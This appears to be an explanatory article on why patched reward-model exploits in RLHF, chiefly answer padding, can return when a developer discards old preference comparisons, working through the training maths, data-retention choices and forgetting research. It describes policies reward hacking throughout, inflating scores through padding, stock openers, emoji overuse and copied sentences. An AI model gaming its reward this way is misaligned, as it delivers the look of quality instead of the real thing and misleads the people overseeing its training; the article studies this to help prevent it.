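# How patched reward exploits return when old preference data is discarded

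## Reward models, exploits and patches

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, using people's judgements of its answers. A reward model learns from those judgements to score answers, and the developer then trains the policy to produce answers that score well. The score only approximates quality, so the policy can learn habits that raise the score without improving the answers. Developers fix this by collecting judgements against the habit and retraining the reward model with them. A later retraining can undo the fix if it leaves those judgements out.

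Padding is a simple example. Suppose people ask a model about the health benefits of regular exercise. One answer takes ten words to list a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. Another makes the same three points in about forty words, adding mentions of jogging, cycling and cortisol levels. The reward model scores the long answer higher, and the policy drifts towards padding everything. Raters grow tired of this and mark padded answers down. The developer retrains the reward model on these ratings, so padding now lowers the score and the policy goes back to short answers. Some rounds later, the developer trains a new reward model on only the latest comparisons. The policy has stopped padding, so hardly any of those comparisons contain a padded answer. The new reward model therefore doesn't learn to score padding low, and the padding returns.

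The story is a composite, but its early steps are well documented. The two exercise answers come from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which found that reward models and AI judges preferred the wordier of two matched answers about 60% of the time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and Xu, 2023) had already traced most of the reward gained in RLHF to longer responses. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

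Reward models differ in whether they favor wordy or concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model built on the older DeBERTa network scored correct solutions to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. Four other open reward models did better when the correct solution was concise, one of them by 25 percentage points. Because padding raises scores under some reward models and lowers them under others, retraining a reward model can introduce or remove the exploit.

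### The training loop

A round of RLHF starts with comparisons. Each holds a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a rater, human or AI, judged better. The developer fits the reward model to these labels, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise contests into a strength for each contestant. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b as

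P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ turns any score difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the padded answer scores 2 and the concise one scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose the padded answer 73% of the time. The training loss is about 0.31 if a rater does choose the padded answer, and −log(0.27), or about 1.31, if the rater chooses the concise one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, so when raters repeatedly choose the concise answer, the padded answer's score falls below the concise one's.

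Only score differences matter in this formula, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding 10 to every score changes no predictions. The comparisons therefore supply no absolute standard of a good answer. Only training data that compares padded answers with better ones, together with whatever the network's starting weights already contain, holds down the score of padding.

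With the reward model in place, the developer trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses likelier. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the whole loop to language models, trained the policy on a modified reward:

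R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)].

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy, and ρ is the original language model, which serves as a reference. The logarithm is large when the policy is much more likely than the reference model to produce the response. Its average over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to Ziegler and colleagues, one purpose of this KL penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. Lambert describes it as the most popular restraint of its kind, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

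The penalty slows exploitation but doesn't prevent it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy that maximises this kind of objective, which produces each response with a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A modest scoring error can therefore have a large effect on the policy's behaviour. With β at 0.5, a one-point advantage for the padded answer multiplies its odds against the concise one by e², or about 7.4.

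As training changes the policy, its responses stop resembling the ones that raters compared, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected new comparisons from the current policy during training and periodically retrained the reward model. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's outputs. The new comparisons made little difference for the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style.

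*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the same procedure as an explicit sequence of rounds. In round k, the policy from round k − 1 generates pairs of responses, a rater labels them, and the developer trains a reward model and then trains the policy against it. The advantage of fresh comparisons is that they show how the policy behaves now, but this also means they contain almost no examples of a bad behaviour the policy has stopped producing.

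### Exploits and patches

An exploit is a behaviour that raises the reward model's score without making the response better. Experimenters need a separate measure to judge whether responses are better, and they generally use a benchmark or a much larger reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to reply as a clinical counsellor and tested it on a separate counselling benchmark. The benchmark score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of the run, while the reward model's score kept climbing. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. When they trained a model on short stories instead, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic". A single "Okay" does no harm, so a rater who compares two isolated replies could easily miss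 that the model uses it too often.

Slight imbalances in the comparisons may be enough to create an exploit. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one response used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then built matched pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On these pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had apparently turned a weak tendency in the training data into a general rule that conflicted with people's preferences.

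A patch is a set of comparisons that a developer adds so that the retrained reward model penalises a known exploit. Bharadwaj and colleagues made artificial patches by exaggerating one of the five features in a response and labelling the exaggerated version as worse. Further training on these comparisons partly corrected the reward models. Their disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases, and the average gap between how often the models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

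Ordinary labelling can also patch an exploit, but only if labellers object to the behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and some seem to have treated copied sentences as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. More labels from the same people under the same instructions would have reinforced the copying.

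### What goes into the next retraining

After several rounds of comparisons, the developer has to choose which ones to train the reward model on. Latest-only retraining uses only the current round's comparisons. A sliding window uses the last few rounds, or a fixed number of the newest comparisons. Accumulation uses all comparisons so far. The table shows what happens to a patch that a developer collected in round 2 and never collected again.

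| Data rule | Training data in round 5 | Does it contain the round-2 patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Latest-only retraining | Round 5 | No; the patch dropped out in round 3 |
| Sliding window of three rounds | Rounds 3 to 5 | No; the patch dropped out in round 5 |
| Accumulation | Rounds 1 to 5 | Yes |

A window therefore postpones the loss. Accumulating data from every round avoids it, but Wolf and colleagues point out that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They also test an intermediate rule that samples from every round and keeps the total amount of data constant, so an old patch stays in the data but makes up a shrinking share of it.

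The developer also chooses where the retraining starts. A reinitialised reward model starts each round from the same base checkpoint, a saved copy of a network that has not yet learned any of the comparisons. A warm-started one continues from the previous round's reward model. Ziegler and colleagues combined reinitialisation with accumulation. They retrained the reward model 19 times after its first training, each time putting a new random output layer on the original language model and making one pass through all the labels to date. Wolf and colleagues likewise start every reward model from the same base, whichever data rule they apply. (What other developers do is a separate matter, and many of them disclose little about it.)

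A warm-started reward model begins the round with the old penalty in its weights, but training on data without the patch may gradually remove it. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it had learned when it is trained further on data that lacks it. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, and French (1999) recounts their best-known experiment in the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, then on the sums that involve a two. Within one to five trials on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by trial 15 it was zero.

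People forget too, but gradually. French attributes the abrupt forgetting in such a network to its use of a single set of weights for everything it has learned, so that changing the weights to fit new material also changes the answers to the old. In a companion experiment with word lists, McCloskey and Cohen found that the network could learn old and new material perfectly when trained on both together, so the forgetting came from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity. The loss can also be less complete than it looks. According to work that French reviews, some networks that fail every test on the old material relearn it very quickly, though others do not.

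A reinitialised reward model cannot forget in this strict sense. If the developer goes back to the base checkpoint and trains on round 5 alone, the new model never learns from the round-2 comparisons, so it has no padding penalty to lose. The two cases look identical from outside, since last month's reward model scored padding low and this month's does not, but they differ in which remedies can work. A method that protects old weights may help a warm-started reward model but not a reinitialised one, which has no weights trained on the old comparisons. Putting those comparisons back into the training data can help both.

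### Old exploits and new ones

A policy that starts exploiting its reward model again after a patch may have found a different weakness. For example, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty, a correction subtracted from the score rather than a set of comparisons. The model's responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty seems to have caused the shift.

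Baldo and colleagues saw something similar with a patch in the full sense. They paired good counselling replies with replies to the same prompts that showed at least one known exploit, and added the resulting 15,000 or so comparisons to the roughly 30,000 originals. The retrained reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, but the behaviours behind this were mostly different from those in the earlier run. All the old comparisons were still in the training data, so keeping them evidently does not stop a policy from finding unpatched exploits.

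The return of an old exploit is a narrower failure and looks more avoidable, because the developer has already found the problem and collected the comparisons that dealt with it. It is also easy to misdiagnose, since an exploit can return because the original patch was too weak, as the partial gains in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggest, and not because old data was discarded. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing reward models trained with and without the old patch data, from the same starting point and on the same amount of data.

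## Which preference data developers keep and which they drop

The padding example assumes that the developer trains the reward model on only the latest comparisons. Published accounts of large language models mostly describe the safer practice of keeping earlier comparisons as new ones are added. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023, 2024 and 2026 reported training reward models on comparisons from every round. Developers have been readier to discard old data when training the policy itself. The clearest case of a reward model trained on a sliding window is an older, much smaller system that learned to play Atari games.

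### Early practice

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and chose the one in which better things happened. For the Atari games, the researchers kept only the newest 3,000 labels and looped over them to train the reward model. A run with human raters used about 5,500 labels, so by the end they had discarded the oldest 2,500, including the initial 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy.

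Keeping only the latest 3,000 labels was meant to give new labels enough weight once the total grew large, since the policy's behaviour might have shifted by then. The newest 500 labels make up 17% of a 3,000-label buffer but only 9% of the full 5,500. A developer could give new labels the same weight without deleting old ones by sampling the new ones more often, although each old label would then count for less.

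Christiano and colleagues changed six parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributed, but they did not compare the buffer with the full history. In the closest test, they did the opposite of discarding old labels and trained the reward model only on labels from the start of training. The policies did badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. This result is a good reason to collect new labels throughout training, but it is little help in deciding whether to discard the old ones.

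Researchers working on language models soon began keeping old preference data and adding to it. Ziegler and colleagues were already retraining on all their labels in 2019, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar routine at Anthropic. Crowdworkers compared responses from the best current policies. Roughly once a week, the researchers mixed these comparisons with the existing ones, trained new reward models on the mixture and then trained new policies. The final reward model, trained on all the data, matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test comparisons from the earliest set of models and 67% of those from the latest. Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart.

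They also noticed that reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, which limits the comparisons people can make. They partly dealt with this by giving crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different points in training and from different rounds. This practice should also help preserve patches. If raters still see padded responses from an old policy, they will keep marking padding down, and even the latest comparisons will contain some of the penalty. How much a developer loses by discarding old comparisons therefore depends partly on which models produced the responses in the new ones.

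### Llama 2 and the rhyming poems

Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained the final helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data sampled from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The public comparisons involved other developers' models, but the researchers saw no harm from them and thought they might help prevent reward hacking (exploiting the reward model). Like Ziegler and colleagues, they also collected new comparisons as the policy changed, before each new version.

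Meta treated the policy differently. It trained the early versions by rejection sampling, in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring ones. Up to version 3, the candidate answers came only from the previous version. The models kept improving overall, but version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues report that this dealt with the problem and considerably improved performance, though they give no figures.

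Version 3 lost a skill through forgetting in the policy. No patched exploit returned, and Meta was pooling comparisons for its reward models. The evidence is also informal, since the researchers noticed the decline through qualitative analysis. Still, the episode shows that a model can improve overall while losing a specific ability, which an overall score would probably have hidden. A lost penalty for an exploit could go unnoticed in the same way.

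### Two reports from 2024

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how the developers patched reward exploits. After each round of training, they looked for signs that the policy was exploiting the reward model and built comparisons that highlighted the pattern, using responses from early and late in that round. They found that 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely fix a given weakness in the reward model. Professional annotators also compared responses from models at several stages of training. Because this labelling was slow, each round used all the human comparisons available when it began, which might not include any of the current policy's responses.

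The human comparisons clearly accumulated over the three rounds, but it is less clear from the description whether each small patch also stayed in the training data. A patch would be easy to lose. The reward model's main dataset held up to 2.4 million comparisons, so a patch of 100 pairs is about 0.004% of it. If a developer later trained on a random tenth of the data, a 20-pair patch would shrink to about two pairs.

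For its next generation of models, Meta chose preference data differently for the reward model and the policy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, with the reward model trained in each round on all the preference data then available. The final stage of policy training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a reward model, making the preferred response in each comparison more likely relative to the rejected one. For this stage, Meta used only the latest batches, or "primarily" the latest according to another passage, because they better matched what the current policy wrote.

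Under this arrangement, a patch from round 2 still influences the policy in round 6 indirectly, through the reward model. The reward model chooses the best of typically 10 to 30 candidate answers to a prompt, and the policy learns from the chosen answers. DPO then trains the policy further without the old comparisons. If the latest batches favoured long answers, DPO could bring padding back even though the reward model still penalised it. Meta does not report this happening, so it is only a possibility that follows from the design. The risk would be greater for a developer who used DPO without a reward model, since only the policy's weights could then retain any effect of the discarded comparisons.

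For Llama 3, Meta also discarded comparisons, regardless of age, if the strength of the annotator's preference fell in the bottom two grades of a four-step scale. Some exploits involve faults too small to produce a stronger preference. For example, a rater might only slightly prefer a reply without the "Okay" that Baldo and colleagues' counselling model came to overuse. That comparison would then never reach the reward model, even in the round that produced it.

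### Reports since 2025

Some recent reward models are trained on large fixed collections of comparisons rather than on data gathered in successive rounds. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained reward models on two such collections. One was the 270,000 GPT-4o-labeled comparisons behind Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The other was 80,000 comparisons that the Skywork project had selected from existing datasets. Using both in full worked better than using samples of them. Skywork's next models, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), were trained only on a curated set of 26 million comparisons. Developers who work this way select data by quality, so they keep a patch's comparisons, however old, only if they pass the selection.

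*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of repeated retraining. It covers 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta added each new batch of comparisons to the existing ones and trained a new reward model on the total. The reward model from September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's test comparisons drawn from recorded conversations. On the next three batches, it agreed with them on only 56% to 58%, not far above chance. By December, a reward model trained on all four batches scored 74.2% on the September comparisons.

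New comparisons were evidently necessary, and adding them did not erase what the reward model had learned from the old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this retention to the consistent instructions they gave annotators, which kept labels from different months compatible. They did not train a comparison model without the old batches, so their figures don't measure how much the old data helped.

They again favoured recent material for the policy, rebuilding the rejection-sampling data for every version from the latest user traffic. In a live test, they also compared reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations with training on prompts from older ones. The recent prompts raised their measure of how deeply users engaged by 10.6%. This is good evidence for using fresh prompts, but not for or against keeping old comparisons.

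One episode came close to the full sequence of exploit and patch. Version 12 used far too many emojis. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta changed the annotation instructions and the data mix, and emoji use returned to a moderate level over the next three versions and did not rebound. This fits the idea that accumulating preference data helps keep a patched exploit from returning, but three versions is a short trial, and there was no comparison with a system that discarded its old data.

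When generating pairs of responses for annotators, Meta also removed some whose lengths or numbers of emojis differed too much, so that the reward model would not learn to judge by such features. But a patch against padding consists largely of pairs that differ in length. A strict filter would remove those too, leaving the reward model with little evidence about whether longer responses are better or worse.

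It is hard to judge how typical any of this is of the leading developers in 2026. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls the collection of human comparisons one of the most opaque parts of the process. He knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown.

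### Reasons for dropping data

The best-documented reason for dropping old preference data is that developers want the data to match the current policy. This explains both the Atari buffer and Llama 3's choice of data for DPO. The evidence for this practice is thinner than its popularity suggests. Lambert considers comparisons from the current family of models important, but describes the need for them as "not well documented". A need for new data also doesn't establish that old data does harm.

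Developers also drop data because its quality is poor, which can look like dropping it because it is old. Lambert explains that in a typical contract with a data supplier, comparisons arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are partly for settling the instructions, so developers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. If one of those batches contained comparisons that patched an exploit, cleaning the data could remove them.

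None of these developers gives computing requirements as a reason for having deleted comparisons, although *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) argues that retraining on both new and historical data may be impractical because of the computing it requires and because of data privacy. Over six rounds of equal size, retraining on all the accumulated data means processing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 batches, 3.5 times the six needed when each round uses only the latest data. Meta evidently accepted the extra computing for all six rounds of Llama 3. Developers also have some reason to keep using the comparisons they have bought, since Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000.

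A change in the raters' instructions may be the strongest reason to drop old comparisons, though how much it influences developers in practice is conjecture. Suppose that raters once preferred replies with emojis and that new instructions tell them to prefer plain ones. If 3,000 old comparisons favour emojis and 1,000 otherwise similar new ones favour plain replies, a reward model that fits all of them will predict a 75% preference for emojis. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. The old data would then stop the new patch from working, and the developer would do better to remove or relabel the old comparisons. People's views can also change without new instructions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, during which both government policy and public opinion shifted. Neither case justifies discarding a whole round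 of data, since most of its labels may still be valid.

Privacy requirements could force a developer to delete comparisons. A legal duty to erase one person's data would probably remove scattered comparisons. A fixed limit on how long a company may store conversations would be more serious for patches, because it would act as a sliding window, deleting everything past a certain age. None of these developers reports losing comparisons in either way. Meta removed identifying information from user conversations before annotators saw them, but this limits what enters the data and doesn't delete comparisons later.

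A developer may also never have had the old data. Zhang and colleagues designed their experiments around this situation, which they consider typical of people who adapt an open model without access to the data behind it. Such a developer can continue training a published reward model on new comparisons but can't include the original ones.

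## How a reward model loses a penalty

A reward model can lose its penalty for padding even if raters dislike padding as much as ever. This can happen simply because the new comparisons contain no padded answers. The reason lies in the training loss, which is easiest to examine with a simplified reward model that adds up points for a few features of an answer.

### Why concise answers teach nothing about padding

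Suppose the reward is

r(x, y) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wf.

Each f is a feature of the answer, such as accuracy or politeness, and each weight sets how many points that feature is worth. The last feature, f, is padding. It equals 1 for a padded answer and 0 for a concise one, and w is its weight. In any one comparison, let m be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Let d be the difference in padding: +1 if only the preferred answer is padded, −1 if only the rejected answer is, and 0 if both or neither are. The Bradley–Terry loss for the comparison is −log σ(m), and its gradient with respect to w is

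∂L/∂w = −(1 − σ(m)) · d.

Training moves w a small step opposite to the gradient. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the probability the reward model gave the wrong outcome, so a surprising label causes a larger change. But when d is 0, the whole gradient is 0, however badly the reward model predicted the label. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of product for full-sized reward models. In the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score, the size of the gradient is exactly the prediction error times the distance between the two answers' representations.

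The reward model can therefore learn about padding from a comparison only if one answer has more of it than the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, gives a similar example in which every rejected response is obviously bad, so the model may learn coarse preferences about format but not subtle ones about truthfulness. The need for a difference may be one reason InternLM2's developers built their patches from responses early and late in a round, since an exploit that develops during training will often appear in only one of them.

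Once a successful patch stops the policy from padding, every d in the next round's comparisons is 0, so the new data contains no evidence about whether padding is good or bad.

In practice, a few padded answers will probably remain. Suppose a share q of the comparisons are between answers that differ in padding but are otherwise equal, and the padded answer wins a fraction p of those. The average gradient is then q(σ(w) − p), which reaches zero when σ(w) = p, so even a small q leads to the right weight with enough training. But if q is one in a hundred, w moves only a hundredth as far per step as it would if every comparison differed in padding. A developer who makes a single pass through the data, as Ziegler and colleagues did, may stop long before w reaches that value.

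The way a developer builds a patch also affects how quickly the reward model learns it. Xie and colleagues found that, among comparisons with nearly equal prediction errors, the gradient grew with the distance between the two responses' representations. Reasoning problems, where a correct and an incorrect solution can look almost identical, had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Two counselling replies that differ only in an opening "Okay" would presumably also have similar representations, so the reward model may learn little from such a pair even though it isolates the exploit. Scaling each comparison's loss to offset the distance improved the researchers' reward models, with gains of over 5% on reasoning.

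Experiments suggest that good behaviour can make preference data less informative. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot from synthetic comparisons. They varied the policy's total training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training produced better policies, but the resulting reward models were worse at training a new policy from scratch. In an example from the longest runs, the comparisons were concentrated on good behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suspect this left the reward model with too little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. They had kept the earlier comparisons, so the problem can arise without anyone deleting data.

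Earlier work found no significant increase in such failures in a simpler environment, but later evidence is more mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that repaired reward functions could train new policies to near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose policy got worse when its training ran much longer than the training used during the repair.

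### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. In round 1, raters still prefer padded answers, which win 62% of comparisons that are otherwise equal. The best-fitting weight on padding satisfies σ(w) = 0.62, so w = ln(0.62/0.38), or about +0.5. In round 2, the developer collects patch data in which padded answers win only 12% of the time. Round 3 contains no padding. The table shows the weight that a reinitialised reward model would learn from each choice of data.

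| Training data | Padded answers win | Weight on padding |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 62% | +0.5 |
| Round 2 | 12% | −2 |
| Rounds 1 and 2, in equal numbers | 37% | −0.53 |
| Round 3 | No such comparisons | The default, assumed to be +0.5 |

Retraining on only the latest data in round 3 leaves w wherever the base model and the rest of the training put it. We assume here that this default is +0.5, so the reward model again predicts that a padded answer will beat an equally good concise one 62% of the time. The two-point penalty is gone, even though nobody has expressed a new preference.

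Accumulation keeps the penalty but weakens it considerably, because it also keeps the misleading labels from round 1. The round 3 comparisons don't change w, since they have no gradient for padding, but the balance between the first two rounds does. If round 1 supplied three times as many padding comparisons as round 2, padded answers would win 49.5% of the total and w would be about −0.02. Above a ratio of about 3.2 to 1, w becomes positive and the model rewards padding again, even though the developer has discarded nothing.

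Other features can also offset a weak penalty more easily. Suppose padded answers mention more details, and the reward model gives them 0.8 points for seeming thorough. With a padding weight of −2, the padded answer scores 1.2 points lower overall. With the pooled weight of −0.53, it scores 0.27 points higher. So keeping all the data protects a patch only if the patch is large enough, or if the developer removes or corrects the early labels that contradict it.

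### Starting from the old weights

A warm-started reward model begins each update from its previous parameters, so it enters round 3 with w at −2. In the simplified model, padding has its own weight and the new comparisons give that weight no gradient, so the penalty stays in place. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a current system that warm-starts its reward model in this way and alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy.

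The exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step to discourage overfitting. If it shrinks w by 0.1% per step, after 1,000 steps a penalty of −2 becomes −2 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about −0.74, and the predicted chance that a padded answer wins rises from 12% to 32%. Decay alone can bring the weight close to zero but can't make it positive.

Weights in a reward model probably shrink much more slowly than 0.001 per step. In AdamW, a standard training algorithm, the shrinkage per step is the learning rate times a decay coefficient. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001. Assuming a fairly high decay coefficient of 0.1, each step would remove a millionth of the weight. Over about 9,600 steps, the length of one of their runs,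 a penalty would shrink by about 1%. At such settings, weight decay is a poor explanation for a penalty that disappears within a round or two.

Decay can work differently when the developer trains a small add-on to a frozen network, as Christian and colleagues did using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Shrinking the add-on brings the network back towards the base model. If the base model favours padding, the penalty would drift towards that preference and could eventually become a reward. This too would be very slow at realistic decay rates.

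### How new comparisons disturb an old penalty

Real networks represent an answer as a long list of numbers, and many features, including padding, share those numbers. Training on accuracy or tone can therefore change how the networks score padding, a side effect researchers call interference.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, analyse how training changes the scores of responses outside the current comparison. Take a reward model that computes its score as u · h, where h is the representation of an answer and u is the list of weights in the last layer. Consider only changes to u. One training step on a new comparison, with representations h⁺ for the preferred answer and h⁻ for the rejected one, changes the score gap between a padded and a concise answer by

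η(1 − σ(m)) · (h_padded − h_concise) · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where η is the learning rate. The last two brackets are multiplied as vectors, so their product measures how far the two differences point in the same direction. If they are at right angles, the new comparison leaves the padding penalty alone. If they overlap, it does not.

For example, suppose that the new comparisons favour thorough answers and that the network represents thoroughness and padding in partly similar ways. If both differences have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5, training that adds 4 points to the score of a thorough answer also adds 2 points to the score of a padded one, which cancels a penalty of −2. This can happen even if none of the new comparisons contain padding. Comparisons that favour short, direct answers might instead strengthen the penalty. Training usually changes the representations as well as the last layer,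 so a developer can't calculate the total effect this easily in advance.

The same kind of calculation explains which old examples a network is likely to forget. A training step on new data changes the loss on an old example by roughly −η times the inner product of the two gradients. When that product is negative, a step that improves the fit to the new data worsens the fit to the old example. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested this in language models by sorting questions by whether a model already answered them correctly, then training it on the ones it got wrong. Among the mastered questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training, forgetting was concentrated in the third with the strongest conflict.

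A penalty's exposure to interference may depend on the exploit. *One Bias After Another* looked for a length direction in the last-layer representations of five reward models by subtracting the average for concise correct solutions from the average for wordy ones. Removing this direction reduced the length bias without lowering the models' overall accuracy. The same method worked for biases against hedged answers and towards particular answer positions, but it was less effective against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Padding may therefore fit the simplified model, where it has a separate weight, fairly well, while flattery may be more entangled with other features. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment examined finished reward models and did not train them on further comparisons.

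The form of the reward model matters as well. DPO produces what Razin and colleagues call an implicit reward model, whose scores come from the probabilities that the policy gives to responses. They found that implicit reward models rely more on particular words. Raising the score of one response may leave the score of another with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. A penalty for padding learned through DPO might therefore cover only the kinds of padding seen in training, and the policy could evade it with new wording before any forgetting took place.

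### Evidence of forgetting since 2025

The most direct evidence comes from *HPSv3++* (2026), which further trained a version of an existing image reward model on about 191,000 comparisons of images from a newer generator. The model's accuracy on the new test sets rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for visual quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for following the prompt. On the older test set, it fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. This loss is small, but the developers used old comparisons to block updates that conflicted with them. Without a run that lacked this protection, it is hard to judge how much accuracy the model would otherwise have lost. Average accuracy over a whole test set could also hide a large change in one narrow penalty.

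Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, did run an unprotected version, though with a different kind of model. Their networks predicted what would happen next in simple games, and they used the Bradley–Terry loss to train the networks on comparisons of realistic and unrealistic sequences. After 100,000 labels, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the average prediction error in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from 0.0377 to 0.0428. Choosing comparisons where the model was most uncertain reduced the error to 0.0257 instead. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen comparisons can overwrite predictions that were already correct. Ordinary fine-tuning improved predictions in the other four test environments, so forgetting was not inevitable.

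Language models can forget much more when the new material is very different. In *Forget About It* (2025), three models trained first on mathematics and then on law scored zero on mathematics afterwards. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.59 when trained on both subjects together. A score of exactly zero may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Successive rounds of preference data are also usually much more alike than mathematics and law, so the result is a poor guide to how much a reward model forgets between rounds.

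The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks either by supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers or by reinforcement learning on the models' own answers. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting for the same performance on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same result, and both papers attributed it mainly to the use of the model's own answers in reinforcement learning. Reward models learn from fixed labels, so their training looks more like supervised fine-tuning, but neither group tested reward models.

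Of the measurements Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's output probabilities had changed on the new task, measured by KL divergence. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In language models, the figure for KL divergence was 71%. A warm-started reward model could therefore lose a penalty even if its weights hardly change. The researchers say they cannot explain how larger changes on a new task disrupt old knowledge.

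Even the change in a model's outputs can be a misleading measure of forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found considerable forgetting when models that handle both images and text learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. It argues that changes measured on the new task predict forgetting only when the old and new tasks are close enough. For a reward model, this implies that stable scores on the current policy's concise answers are weak evidence that scores on padded answers are also stable, so the developer has to score some padded answers to check.

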